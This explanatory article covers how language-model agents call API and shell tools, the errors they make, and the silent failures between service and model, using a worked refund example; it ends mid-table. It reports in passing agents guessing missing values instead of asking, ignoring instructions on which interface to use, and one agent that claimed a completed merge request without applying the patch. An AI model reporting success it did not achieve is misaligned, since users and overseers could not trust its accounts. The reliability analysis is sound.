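# Delegating tasks to language-model agents through APIs and command-line tools: how they fail and how people check them

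## What it means to delegate a task through an API or a command line

A language-model agent is a large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, that repeatedly chooses an action and receives the result until it stops. Once a developer connects it to other software, it can carry out requests made in ordinary words, such as correcting a customer's record or reorganising a folder of files. Without that connection, "you become its hands", as Granados (2026) puts it for the Agentic AI Foundation, because the model suggests the steps and the person carries them out.

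The two common kinds of connection, APIs and command lines, are both much older than language models. An API (application programming interface) is a set of operations that a service offers to other programs. A shop's API might let a program look up an order or refund a payment if the request is in the expected format. A command line is a text window where a person types instructions to a computer, and a shell is the program that reads and runs them. The default shell on Linux is Bash. A Bash command has up to three parts: the name of a utility, option flags and arguments. For example, `find /workspace -type f -amin +60` lists the files in the `/workspace` folder that nobody has opened in the past hour.

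A tool is one operation that an agent may call. It can be as narrow as looking up an order or as broad as a whole shell. Each tool has a schema, a machine-readable description of its name, its parameters (the values a caller supplies) and the types those values may take. The wrapper is the software between the model and the service. It describes the tools to the model, carries out the calls and passes back the results. *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (Alier Forment, Casañ Guerrero and colleagues, 2026) calls the wrapper the "agent scaffolding". *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (Bui, 2026) reserves "scaffolding" for assembling an agent before the first request and uses "harness" for the software that runs it afterwards.

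### The agent loop

The wrapper first assembles a prompt from the tool schemas, standing instructions, a few facts about the working environment and, last, the user's own words. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, prints part of the tool list for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The shell entry has a one-line description and parameters for the command, the folder to run it in and a time limit. Only the command is required. The list also includes a weather tool whose name mentions a forecast but whose description mentions weather alerts for a US state. Its parameters are a latitude and a longitude. That entry is only an illustration, but such a mismatch would matter in a working system because the model has little other information about the tool. Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that the model receives the schema and later the result, but never the code that runs in between.

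The model then generates text, which may be a message to the user or a call. A call consists of a tool's name and a value for each parameter, usually in JSON, a plain-text format for labelled data. If the tool is a shell, the value is a command. The call has no effect until the wrapper reads it and runs the operation. The wrapper then adds the output to the prompt as text, with an identifier that links the result to its call, and sends the prompt back to the model, which writes another call or a message.

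A model retains nothing between requests, so the wrapper normally resends the whole history each time, and the prompt grows with every step. Alier Forment and colleagues measured the text that passed through the coding agent they used to build their own study and found a ratio of input to output of 437 to 1. An agent mostly reads, and most of what it reads is the output of earlier calls.

The loop ends when the model sends a message without a tool call, and control returns to the user. The basic loop doesn't check that message against what happened to the files or accounts. The loop can also end for other reasons, such as the model reaching its output length limit, and the wrapper's developer has to handle those cases separately.

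Suppose a shopkeeper types: "Refund every October order that arrived more than seven days late." The agent has three tools, `list_orders`, `get_shipment` and `create_refund`. The trace below uses invented orders and shortened JSON.

| Step | What the model writes | What the wrapper returns | Annotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `list_orders(placed_from="2026-10-01", placed_to="2026-10-31")` | Orders 1041 ($64.00), 1058 ($18.00) and 1077 ($29.50) | The model has taken "October order" to mean an order placed in October. |
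| 2 | `get_shipment(order_id=1041)` | `promised: 2026-10-10, delivered: 2026-10-21` | Eleven days late, so the order qualifies. The model does this subtraction itself. |
| 3 | `get_shipment(order_id=1058)` | `promised: 2026-10-14, delivered: 2026-10-18` | Four days late, so no refund. |
| 4 | `get_shipment(order_id=1077)` | `promised: 2026-10-24, delivered: 2026-11-01` | Eight days late, so the order qualifies. |
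| 5 | `create_refund(order_id=1041, amount=64.00)` | `status: succeeded` | Money leaves the account. The request did not specify an amount, and the model has chosen the full price. |
| 6 | `create_refund(order_id=1077, amount=29.50)` | `status: succeeded` | The second refund. |
| 7 | "I refunded two late October orders, for a total of $93.50." | Nothing | There is no call, so the loop ends. |

If the shop has a command-line program, an agent with a shell could do the same job by writing a short script that fetches the orders, works out the delays and issues the refunds in a single run. That takes fewer steps, but the dates of individual orders might never enter the prompt, and a mistake in the script would apply to every order before any output reached the model.

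### API tools and the shell

The three refund tools limit the agent to listing orders, looking up shipments and paying refunds. Many services now publish such tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared format for listing and calling tools that lets any compatible wrapper use a service without custom code. Anthropic introduced MCP in 2024, and its main development kits get close to half a billion downloads a month, according to the announcement of its July version (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

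A shell accepts any command and usually runs it with all the rights of the person who started the shell. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, runs shell commands "as your user" by default, according to makandra cards' *Claude Code Sandbox*. An agent that needs a shell to look up late orders can therefore also delete the shopkeeper's files or read passwords stored on the machine. *MCP vs CLI for AI Agents* (Malik, Talasu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a customer database. An agent logged in as administrator can use a shell to run the requested query or to delete the table, whereas a dedicated query tool can allow only reads.

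An API tool can return labelled fields of known types, whereas a shell command returns free text whose layout may vary between systems. Malik and colleagues note that the standard command for listing files prints different columns on different versions of Unix, and that one extra header line can make a later command in a chain miscount. Their paper, written by Microsoft engineers who favour MCP for anything beyond a single user's machine, is a conceptual comparison and includes no experiment on how often such problems occur.

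Developers can limit a shell's reach by running it in a sandbox, which uses the operating system to restrict the files and network addresses that commands can touch. Anthropic's documentation warns that its per-command sandbox does not cover MCP servers, the programs that provide MCP tools, and Codex's sandbox does not cover them either. Even a narrow tool can do something drastic within its scope, such as when `create_refund` pays the wrong person.

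A fixed list of operations may lack the one a task needs. Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues (2026), in *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation*, gave agents 729 office tasks on three business platforms. Agents with off-the-shelf MCP tools completed 33 to 39 per cent of them, depending on the model, while agents with a terminal completed 73 to 79 per cent. When asked to order an iPad, the MCP agent found it in the catalogue but had no tool for placing an order, so it filed a support ticket instead.

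Having more tools did not solve this problem. With GPT-5.4, the MCP agent completed 18.5 per cent of tasks on ServiceNow, where it had 83 specialised tools, and 62.8 per cent on ERPNext, where it had seven general ones. Replacing the catalogue with a single generic tool that could send any API request closed nearly all of the gap with the shell agent. The shell agent's advantage therefore came mostly from its broader access, not from the shell itself. That breadth also makes a shell risky. The success rates do not capture this risk, because the scoring checked whether the requested change was present, not whether anything else had changed. A separate audit by the same team found that unintended changes were rare with either kind of agent.

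*Matched Capabilities, Different Behaviors* (Shi, Pang and Li, 2026) compared MCP tools with typed commands by offering the same actions in both forms and running them through the same underlying software. The form affected the results, but neither form was consistently better. Qwen3-14B, a mid-sized model, scored 20.1 with MCP tools and 56.7 with commands in a simulated household, but 64.4 with MCP tools and 59.5 with commands in a simulated web shop. Across 2,004 pairs of runs, 94.3 per cent diverged at some point in what the agent did or what resulted. A model's familiarity with a way of writing actions seems to affect which actions it picks, and a result from one model may not apply to another.

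Many agents have both kinds of access, and users cannot count on them to use the intended one. Alier Forment and colleagues attached an MCP server for GitHub, a site where programmers store code, in 21 trial runs. Agents used the MCP tools exclusively in only six of those runs. Telling the agent in the prompt which interface to use made little difference, but removing the credentials for the other one largely worked. Users should probably assume that an agent with a shell alongside its API tools can do anything the shell allows, whatever its instructions.

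### From commands to requests

Researchers first treated the task as translating English into commands. In *NL2Bash*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2018) collected 9,305 pairs of English sentences and one-line Bash commands, hoping eventually to let anyone operate a computer by stating a goal. Their best system got the whole command right 36 per cent of the time. Later systems used general language models for the same job, but each command still went to the user, who could accept, reject or edit it, as Westenfelder, Hemberg and colleagues (2025) describe in *LLM-Supported Natural Language to Bash Translation*. Two developments removed this review step. In 2022 a method called ReAct had models alternate between reasoning and acting, and in 2023 OpenAI released function calling, in which a model writes a structured call that matches a developer's schema. Developers have since trained models specifically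 to act through tools. Anthropic, for instance, has optimised its models on thousands of successful runs that used its own shell and file-editing schemas.

Programming is the most established use of these agents. According to Bui, every major AI laboratory now offers a command-line agent. Agents also query and update business systems. Austin Parker of Honeycomb, which sells software for monitoring computer systems, said in July 2026 that agents made nearly 20 per cent of the interactive queries on its platform each month.

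A user who makes a request in words no longer sees or chooses the exact operation. A shopkeeper working by hand would open each order and look at the delivery date before pressing the refund button. In the trace, the model interprets "October" as the date of purchase and "refund" as the full price, and neither interpretation appears in the final message. An order placed on 29 September that arrived three weeks late therefore gets no refund. The shopkeeper may have wanted to exclude that order, but never got to consider it.

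*NaSh* (Gyawali, Kallas and colleagues, 2025) describes the same problem for files. The instruction "Delete all log files in the /logs directory" leaves open whether to include subfolders and hidden files, and what counts as a log file. The paper divides work in a shell into developing a command, running it, inspecting the effects and, if necessary, reverting them. A language model makes the first stage easier, but it makes inspection and reversal harder because the user is "more distant from the precise logic behind the execution". Reversal is harder still for calls to outside services, which a local program cannot easily undo. This argument rests on examples, and the loss must depend on the user. An administrator who would have spotted a mistake in the command loses more by delegating than someone who could never have read it. A permission prompt restores some of the chance to catch mistakes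 by asking the user to approve an action before it runs.

### Failures and the end state

A tool can report its own failure. For example, `create_refund` might reply that the order already has a refund. Under the Model Context Protocol specification, such a result carries the field `isError: true` and text that the model can use to correct itself. Malformed requests produce a different kind of error, which the specification allows the wrapper to keep from the model. The *Errors* page for one of the protocol's official development kits states that the model never sees it. A shell signals failure through a non-zero exit code and usually some error text, but the code can be ambiguous. `grep`, which searches for text, also returns a non-zero code when it finds no match.

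In an unsignalled failure, the tool reports success but the result is wrong, partial, stale or empty. Bechard and colleagues found a case on ServiceNow, where an administrator can temporarily act as another user. The agent sent the request to what looked like the right address and got back code 200, the web's code for success. The switch never took effect, because it depended on browser cookies that the agent had not captured. In the refund example, `list_orders` might return the first 50 of 180 orders without any warning. The agent could handle all 50 correctly, and most customers with late orders would still not get refunds.

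The end state is the condition of the files, records or accounts after the agent stops. For the shopkeeper, it is the refunds in the payment records, whatever the agent reports. Alier Forment and colleagues scored their runs this way, querying the code repository after each one for the changes they had requested. In one run, the agent opened a request to merge a change, correctly reported a count of files and exited without an error, but it had never created the branch or applied the patch. The agent's account is still worth reading, though. In another run, a mistake in the researchers' setup caused GitHub to refuse every call from the MCP server, yet the run's cost looked ordinary and the record contained no error. The repository showed that part of the work was missing, but only the agent's closing message identified the faulty credential.

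## Turning a request into the right call

The model can get a call wrong in three ways. The call may not parse, because a bracket is missing or the model has buried it in an explanation. It may parse but break the schema, for example by naming a tool that doesn't exist. Or it may satisfy the schema and still do something the user didn't want. `create_refund(order_id=1058, amount=18.00)` names a real tool and a real order, and the amount is a number, as the schema requires. But order 1058 was only four days late, so it didn't qualify. (Software between the model and the service can also lose or alter a correct call, which is a separate problem.)

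Software can enforce the format and the schema. A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, choosing each from candidates with different probabilities. Constrained decoding removes every candidate that would break the required format. After `"amount":`, only tokens that begin a number remain, so the model can't write "full price". But the schema doesn't record which orders were late, so it permits a refund for either order 1058 or order 1041. Even if a developer added a rule that no refund may exceed the order's total, the wrong customer could still get a refund within that limit.

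Constraining output can help weak models a lot, but it can also do damage. In *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2025) forced a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to output only valid tool names. On one test, this eliminated format errors and so raised its rate of choosing the right tool from 49.5 to 78.1 per cent. On another test, the results were mixed. When Westenfelder and colleagues forced models to begin each answer with the name of a real Bash utility, Llama 3.2 3B improved from 17 to 39 per cent correct, but Qwen2.5-Coder 7B fell from 61 to 8 per cent. Removing stray formatting from the output was safer and raised Qwen2.5-Coder 3B from 26 to 58 per cent.

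### Types of error

*Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a review of 27 papers on agent failures, lists the seven types of tool-use mistake defined by ToolScan, a 2024 benchmark: too few calls, repeated calls, invented function names, wrong argument names, wrong argument types, wrong argument values and badly formatted output. The list has no separate type for choosing a real tool that doesn't suit the task or for leaving out a parameter. The table below divides the errors slightly differently. Its examples come from the refund task, in a shop that also has a `cancel_order` tool.

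| Error | Example | Can a schema check catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong tool | `cancel_order(order_id=1041)`, when the customer already has the goods | No |
| Missing call | The agent never looks up the shipment for order 1077 | No |
| Extra call | The agent sends the refund for order 1041 twice | No |
| Invented tool or parameter | `refund_order(order_id=1041)`, when no such tool exists | Yes |
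| Missing parameter | `create_refund(order_id=1041)`, with no amount | Yes, if the schema marks the amount as required |
| Wrong type | `amount="sixty-four dollars"` | Yes |
| Valid but wrong value | `create_refund(order_id=1058, amount=18.00)` | No |

A missing call is especially hard to notice because it leaves no entry in the log. In the *CodeCompass* (2026) experiments, coding agents had a tool for tracing dependencies in a codebase but did not use it in 51 of 88 trials. In one group of 30 trials about structural dependencies, the tool's main purpose, no agent used it. The agents' mean score was 80.2 per cent without the tool and 99.5 per cent with it. This gap may overstate the tool's value, since the agents chose when to use it and the tasks differed.

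An agent can also make a call too early, before the user has supplied the necessary information. *ToolCritic* (Hamad, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a study of tool use in conversation, counts this as a separate error.

Structured output doesn't stop models from making the wrong number of calls, and may even encourage it. Albayaydh and colleagues cite a result from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a widely used test. In its category for multiple calls, models in a dedicated function-calling mode got the number of calls wrong about 77.5 times on average, compared with 21 for models with ordinary prompts.

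### Which errors are common

*The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (Yeats, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) tests 18 open-weight models, which anyone can download, on 750 requests from the Berkeley leaderboard. Each request needs a single call, and a program checks the model's call against a reference answer. The table shows outcomes for five of the models as percentages of all requests.

| Model | Correct | Wrong value | Wrong type | Missing parameter | Invented tool or parameter | Unneeded call | Unreadable |
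|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| watt-tool-70B | 91.2 | 4.1 | 2.8 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89.5 | 4.8 | 2.7 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 2.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 88.8 | 5.5 | 4.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.1 | 7.2 | 37.1 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 1.6 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 13.7 | 3.7 | 1.9 | 22.0 | 6.3 | 0.3 | 52.1 |

The weakest models mainly make errors of form, such as unreadable output and wrong types. These errors are rare in better models, but the rate of wrong values changes much less. About half of watt-tool-70B's errors were wrong values or unneeded calls, which would pass a schema check. Nearly three quarters of its errors came from Java and JavaScript functions, though these made up only a fifth of the requests. With single Python functions, the model was right 97.5 per cent of the time.

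Those requests were short and clear. In *AgentEscapeBench*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) gave larger models a harder task, escape-room puzzles with unfamiliar tools in which one tool's output becomes another's input. On puzzles with 20 tools and items, Claude Opus 4.6 left out a required parameter 0.3 times per puzzle, over about 100 calls. The figure was 1.1 for GPT-5.4, 10.9 for the older GPT-5 and 13.4 for MiniMax-M2. Only GPT-5 made format errors with any frequency.

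When a call in these puzzles depended on an earlier result, Opus used a value that traced back to that result only 48.0 per cent of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, at 52.6 per cent, and weaker models scored below 20 per cent. The other values were guesses or came from the wrong tool. A wrong guess did little harm here, because the environment reported which parameters were wrong after each failed call. A payment system gives no such hints. Success rates also fell as the chains got longer. Opus solved 90 per cent of the puzzles with five tools and items and 60 per cent of those with 25, while people solved 98.3 and 80 per cent.

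*Agent Seer* (Karumuri, Vemula and Lopes Pegna, 2026) also found that wrong values were the main problem, but no agent carried out a task and no tool ran. Instead, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite read the tool descriptions of an MCP server and wrote test scenarios, including the calls that a good agent should make. A second model then graded those calls, so the grades measure how well Gemini can compose plausible calls. Of the 391 graded records, 77 per cent got full marks for the choice of tool but only 42 per cent for the arguments. A wrong value was the main argument fault in 223 records, five times as many as the next most common fault. Only 3 of 893 calls named a tool that the server did not offer, and all three were real Git commands, such as `fetch`.

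*Enhancing Tool Calling in LLMs with the International Tool Calling Dataset* (Zhang and Zhu, 2026) tested 24 models on part of a collection of 17,540 tasks and 3,571 real APIs. GPT-4o had the best score for selecting tools, but 47 per cent of its selection errors involved tools that don't exist. Because that is a share of its errors, not of its calls, it doesn't necessarily contradict the previous point. Incorrect parameters, as opposed to missing or extra ones, made up 54 per cent of GPT-4o's parameter errors and 55 per cent of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. Both are older models, and both helped to write the reference answers, which may have inflated their scores.

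### What the user meant

Sometimes a value is wrong because the request was ambiguous, rather than because the model made a mistake. In the refund trace, "October order" could also have meant an order delivered in October. That reading would exclude order 1077, which arrived on 1 November, and might include the late order from 29 September. Time zones also shift the boundary. If a customer in New York orders at 11:30 pm on 31 October, a server on Universal Time records the order at 3:30 am on 1 November, and `placed_to="2026-10-31"` may miss it.

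Whether an order is late depends on which promised date applies. Order 1077 arrived eight days after the promised date of 24 October. If that was the date given at checkout, and the shop later emailed the customer a revised date of 27 October, the order was five days late by the revised date and may not qualify. "Refund" could mean the full price or only the shipping charge. If shipping cost $5 per order, the two refunds would total $10 instead of $93.50. All of these readings lead to valid calls, so none would trigger an error.

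The agent can settle some of these points alone. The shop's settings may give the time zone, and a written policy may say what late customers get back. For the rest, asking makes sense if the possible readings lead to different actions and a mistake would cost more than the interruption. Let p be the chance that the agent's guess is wrong, q the chance that the user's answer would correct it, L the cost of acting on a wrong guess and c the cost of the interruption. A question is worth asking when

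p × q × L > c.

Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that the shopkeeper meant shipping only, and that asking would certainly settle the matter. If the shopkeeper did mean shipping only, full refunds would overpay by $83.50, so asking saves about $25 on average and takes the shopkeeper a few seconds. The time zone might affect one order in a thousand, so it is probably not worth asking about.

An agent can also respond to a vague request by stating its assumption and continuing. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) treats this as one of three possible responses, along with asking and failing to notice the vagueness. Stating an assumption suits a written report, which the agent can redo, better than a refund, which may already have gone out by the time the user reads the assumption.

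Agents mostly guess at missing details instead of asking. In NoisyToolBench, a 2024 benchmark cited by Albayaydh and colleagues, models tended to make up a plausible value for a missing parameter. Some later models ask more often, but they differ widely. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) reports an experiment in which three models each attempted 100 simulated office tasks with incomplete instructions and had a tool for questioning the user. GPT-5.2 asked something in 52 per cent of its sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23 per cent and Gemini 3 Flash in none. When GPT-5.2 and Sonnet asked, their first question came on average about halfway through their actions. By then, an agent doing the refund task could have already sent some of the money.

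The newest models still rarely ask about missing details. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tests agents that operate a computer for different kinds of users. On information-finding tasks, where users left out the most, GPT-6 Astra asked a question in 23.0 per cent of cases, Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8 per cent, and no other model in more than 5 per cent.

The wrapper may matter as much as the model. In *AM-Bench* (2026), agents asked for information in 8.5 to 10.7 per cent of runs with most wrappers, but in 26.6 per cent with one, NullClaw. *AM-Bench* estimates that clarification would raise the success rate by about 15 percentage points when the user's goal is underspecified.

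That gain depends on asking the right question. Of the 609 questions in *PersonaCUABench*, 24 per cent concerned something the user had left out, 53 per cent concerned something the user had already stated, and the rest were irrelevant. Within the same tasks, asking was associated with better results for four models and worse results for five, although the simulated users limited how much any question could recover. In *LHAW* (2026), GPT-5.2 asked unnecessary questions in 38 per cent of the trials in which it asked anything, and Gemini models asked too little in 31 per cent. In the programming tasks of *Asking What Matters* (2026), performance often levelled off or fell as the number of questions grew.

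Training can make agents better at deciding when to ask questions. The agent in *CLEAT* (2026), which was trained to do this, asked questions about 85.6 per cent of vague instructions and decided correctly whether to ask in 84 per cent of all cases. Users can also tell agents that they want to be consulted. In *PersonaCUABench*, agents asked in 78 per cent of action tasks when the user wanted to review the action first, and in 16 per cent when the user told them to go ahead.

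Without such an instruction, an agent may choose the right action only by luck. *AgentAbstain* (2026) describes five cases in which a verb had two meanings, such as "finalize", which could mean saving a document or sending it. No model mentioned the ambiguity. A Claude Opus model chose to save, which happened to be safe. An agent that guesses wrong about a request to "clean up" a folder could delete files.

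### Shell commands

A shell tool's schema usually requires only a string, so it accepts almost any command, right or wrong. Judging the command is also harder, because very different commands can do the same job. `du -s .` and `du -d 0 -h` both report how much disk space the current folder uses, one as a plain number and the other in units such as megabytes. Measuring how well models translate English into Bash therefore means deciding whether two commands are equivalent.

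Westenfelder and colleagues checked an earlier test set by hand and found that 113 of its 224 entries were duplicates or contained errors. Their corrected and enlarged set has 300 tasks, each with two correct commands. They then tested ways of judging whether two commands are equivalent, using 300 matching pairs and 300 mismatched ones. When GPT-4 read only the commands, it judged 76 per cent of the pairs correctly. It never accepted a mismatch but rejected about half of the true matches. When the researchers ran the commands and showed GPT-4 the output as well, its accuracy rose to 95 per cent. GPT-4o, the best model at the time for translating instructions into commands, got 74 per cent of the tasks right.

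*Local LLMs for NL2Bash* (Jacobs, Lapon and Naessens, February 2026) reports results on the same tasks for 22 open models that fit on one consumer graphics card. The best, a 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, solved 82 per cent. The two scores are not directly comparable, because Jacobs and colleagues let each model see the output of its commands and try again, up to three turns. Neither study included a frontier model from 2026, so the scores are weak evidence of what today's best agents can do.

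Jacobs and colleagues also found a gap in the earlier scoring, which checked only certain folders for changes. A command that listed files as requested and then deleted the system's configuration folder would have got full marks. They widened the monitoring and wrote realistic wrong commands that were harder to tell from correct ones, such as a command that removes all the files in a folder instead of only the text files. The mismatched pairs behind the 95 per cent figure came from unrelated tasks, so GPT-4 would probably do worse on near misses like these, but Jacobs and colleagues did not rerun that test.

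### What improves calls

Clearer tool names help, especially with small models, which sometimes write a familiar name instead of the one in the schema. Lee and colleagues used this tendency to choose better names. They showed a model a tool's description and had it propose 32 names. For each name, they counted how many of the others differed from it by no more than a set number of characters. The name with the most close matches became the tool's new name, on the theory that the model had seen that pattern most often in training. For example, `Figlet`, which turns text into lettering made of keyboard characters, became `ascii_converter`. The wrapper only needs a list that maps the new names to the old ones.

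With the new names, Llama 3.1 8B invented plausible tools 80 per cent less often. Its accuracy on requests that needed several tools rose from 78.7 to 88.3 per cent, compared with 86.5 per cent when two software engineers wrote the names by hand. Larger models gained less on average, although GPT-4.1-mini improved by 12.1 points on the same kind of request. The effect on whole tasks was modest. In a simulated shop, the new names raised the share of customer requests that Qwen2.5-7B completed from 6.8 to 9.7 per cent.

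Tool descriptions also affect which server a model chooses. *From Docs to Descriptions* (2026) covers 10,831 MCP servers and reports widespread flaws in how they describe their tools. Models chose a well-described server up to 260 per cent more often than others that did the same job. For vague requests, an accurate account of what the tool does mattered most, while completeness mattered more for specific requests. These figures measure how often models choose a server, not whether the task succeeds, and a well-written description would also attract calls to a bad server.

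Overlapping tools make the choice harder. In one test that Lee and colleagues used, where tools have similar functions, even Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose correctly only 75.6 per cent of the time. Albayaydh and colleagues conclude that failures generally increase with the size and variety of the tool set. Merging tools reduces their number, but it could make errors more likely if the merged tool needs a dozen optional parameters. Karumuri and colleagues found that tools with more parameters got somewhat lower scores, whereas servers with more tools did not. The Git server, whose tools had 11.2 parameters on average, scored lowest. One of those parameters, `ref`, meant different things in different tools.

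Another option is to train the model on tool calls. When Zhang and Zhu trained Qwen2.5-7B on their dataset, its score for complete calls, including the values, went from 42.7 to 90.3 out of 100 on their own test. On three outside benchmarks, the precision of its calls rose by only 10 to 18 points.

A separate checker can catch some of the bad calls that remain. Hamad and colleagues trained a small model to spot errors in a conversation and explain them to the agent, which then revised its response. This improved the accuracy of tool calls by up to 13 per cent. Asking the agent to review its own work did not help and sometimes made things worse.

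Yeats and colleagues instead looked for signs of error inside the model. They recorded its internal activity at the last token of each call and trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to separate correct calls from incorrect ones. In most tests, when given one of each, the probe rated the incorrect call as more likely to be wrong over 80 per cent of the time, while chance would give 50 per cent. It also detected types of error missing from its training data. When the researchers trained probes to find wrong values in one dataset and tested them on another, the figure fell to 70 to 75 per cent at best.

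False alarms are the main obstacle to using such a probe. When the researchers set it to catch 90 per cent of the wrong calls, it also flagged about 34 per cent of the correct calls from the largest models and 50 to 60 per cent of those from models with about 8 billion parameters. Suppose one of the large models makes 1,000 calls and 90 are wrong. The probe would catch 81 of them and also flag about 309 correct calls, so roughly four alarms in five would be false. That rate might be tolerable for checking large refunds, but not for checking every order lookup. The method also requires access to the model's internal activity, which customers using a closed model through an API don't have.

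## What is lost between the service and the model

Even a correct call has to pass through several programs, and so does the response. The serving software, which runs the model, extracts the call from the model's text. The wrapper then carries out the call and returns the result as text, which is the model's only information about what happened. If one of these programs drops a call, shortens a list or discards an error, the agent can reason correctly and still reach the wrong conclusion.

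### Calls that change before they arrive

One model might write a call as JSON between tags, another as plain JSON, and a third as something like a line of code. The serving software therefore needs a parser, a program that recognises the model's format. Red Hat, a software company, describes several ways in which parsers fail without reporting an error. A parser may miss a call entirely, so that it never runs, or keep only the first of several calls. It may look for values under the label "arguments" when the model has used "parameters", and so pass on no values. It may also take values from the model's reasoning instead of from the call.

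Suppose the model requests the shipments for orders 1041, 1058 and 1077 in one response, and the parser keeps only the first request. The model gets one valid result and no sign that the other two calls never ran. If the parser keeps a call but loses its arguments, the outcome depends on the schema. `create_refund` requires an order number, so a call without arguments fails visibly. But if both dates in `list_orders` are optional, a call without arguments is valid and returns orders from every month.

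A working system can develop these faults when a new model, or an update to the old one, writes calls slightly differently. Red Hat recommends model-serving software that supports each model's call format and handles several calls per response, but it gives no figures for how often parsers fail. Developers can also run a few known requests after every model change and compare the calls the model wrote with those that reached the service.

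The service can change too. Suppose the shop's developer renames the parameter `placed_to` to `placed_before`, but the wrapper still has the old schema. The model sends `placed_to="2026-10-31"`, which passes a check against that schema. A strict service rejects the unknown parameter, but if the service is lenient and ignores it, the model receives a longer list of real orders, covering everything since 1 October, including November.

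*Tools* (2026), part of the current Model Context Protocol specification, provides a notification for changes to the tool list, but only wrappers that have subscribed receive it. The list also includes a hint about how long it stays fresh, which is five minutes in the specification's example. During that time, a wrapper may go on using an outdated schema. The US National Security Agency's guidance, *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), warns that a server may change unnoticed even after a user has approved it.

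The best protection is a service that rejects unknown parameters and names the valid ones in its error message. The wrapper should show that message to the model. The Model Context Protocol has adopted a proposal, *Input validation errors as tool execution errors*, that removed invalid values from the class of errors that wrappers may withhold.

### Success codes that don't mean success

A response from a web API has a status code and a body. Code 200 means success, but some services return it for any request they process and report the actual outcome in the body. For example, `create_refund` might return code 200 with the body `{"status": "failed", "reason": "card expired"}`. If the wrapper checks only the code and writes "Refund created" instead of passing on the body, the model receives no sign that the refund failed.

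A Model Context Protocol (MCP) server, which sits between the wrapper and the service, has to report such a failure in the protocol's own error field, `isError`. If the server's developer forgets to set this field, the result arrives marked as a success. A server can also provide an output schema, which describes what a tool returns. MCP requires the server's results to follow that schema and recommends that wrappers check that they do. If the schema requires a `refund_id`, this check would catch the failed refund above, assuming the service issues an identifier only when it pays, but it wouldn't catch an identifier that belongs to a different order.

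Code 202, "Accepted", means the service has received the request but hasn't finished processing it. *HTTP Semantics* (Fielding, Nottingham and Reschke, 2022), the standard for how web programs exchange requests and responses, calls this code "intentionally noncommittal". The service may never act on the request, and HTTP has no way to send a new status code later. A model that sees only "accepted" could easily tell the shopkeeper that the refund went through.

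The standard therefore recommends that the response describe the current status and point to a status monitor that the client can check later. MCP has a similar optional extension, in which the server returns an identifier for a long task and the wrapper uses it to check the task's progress. But if the agent's loop ends after the first response, the wrapper might never check again, and the shopkeeper won't learn that an hour later the bank refused the refund. A well-designed tool would return "pending" with the identifier, so that the agent can at least report the refund as unfinished.

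### Partial and outdated data

Services often divide long lists into pages. Suppose the shop had 240 orders in October, and `list_orders` returns the first 100 with a cursor, a short code that the caller sends back to get the next page. If the wrapper removes the cursor to save space, the model receives a well-formed list of 100 orders with no sign that there are 140 more. If the list starts with the oldest orders, the agent will miss every late order from the last part of the month.

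MCP defines a cursor for the list of tools, but leaves cursors for a tool's results to that tool's designer. A good design would make the total count and the next cursor required fields, so that the model receives "100 of 240" with the results. The wrapper could also fetch every page before it returns anything. If the wrapper ignores the cursor for the tool list, the model may never receive the later entries, which could include a refund tool.

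Wrappers also cut long results to save room in the prompt. A shortened result looks complete unless the wrapper adds a note such as "140 lines omitted", which lets the model request the rest.

A complete list can still be out of date. Many services answer requests from a stored copy of the data that lags behind the original. If the shopkeeper refunded order 1041 by hand two minutes ago and the copy doesn't show it yet, the agent may refund the order again. Other programs can also change a record just after the agent has updated it. Fielding and colleagues therefore caution that a successful update only means the change took effect when the service processed it.

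A timestamp on each result would show the model how old the data is. Version tags offer stronger protection. The service sends a tag with each record, and the client returns the tag with its update. If the record has changed since then, the service refuses the update. This keeps an agent with stale data from overwriting newer data, but only if the service checks the tag against the original record.

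### Timeouts and duplicate refunds

Suppose the agent refunds a $5 shipping charge on order 1041. The service pays the customer, but the connection fails before the response arrives. The wrapper gets a timeout, as it would if the request had never reached the service. If the wrapper or the model tries again, the customer gets $10 in total. A rule that refunds can't exceed the order's price would stop a second full refund, but not a second $5 refund.

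An operation is idempotent if repeating it has no further effect. Setting a customer's address is idempotent because doing it twice leaves the same address, but creating a refund normally isn't. Under the HTTP standard, a client shouldn't automatically retry a non-idempotent request unless it knows that a repeat is safe or that the first attempt never took effect.

Each HTTP request has a method, which partly indicates whether a retry is safe. GET reads data and PUT replaces it, and both are idempotent, but POST is not guaranteed to be. MCP's web connection sends every call as a POST request, so the method doesn't distinguish reading a list of orders from paying a refund. A server can label a tool as safe to repeat, but under the specification, wrappers must not trust such labels unless they trust the server.

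The protocol's July 2026 version made this problem more important. According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), a wrapper can no longer reconnect to collect a response it missed. If the connection breaks, the wrapper must send the call again as a new request with a new identifier. According to Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026), the server must treat the broken connection as a cancellation, but it only has to try to stop work "as soon as practical". A payment may already have gone out by then, and the new identifier doesn't link the second attempt to the first. The NSA guidance notes that MCP doesn't directly enforce idempotency and that developers may overlook it.

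The usual solution is an idempotency key, a unique value that the client attaches to a request and reuses for every retry. *The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field* (Jena and Dalal, 2022) proposed a standard way to send one. The table shows how a key changes the outcome.

| Event | Without a key | With a key |
|---|---|---|
| The wrapper requests a $5 refund | The service pays $5 | The service pays $5 and stores the result under the key |
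| The connection breaks | The wrapper gets no response | The wrapper gets no response |
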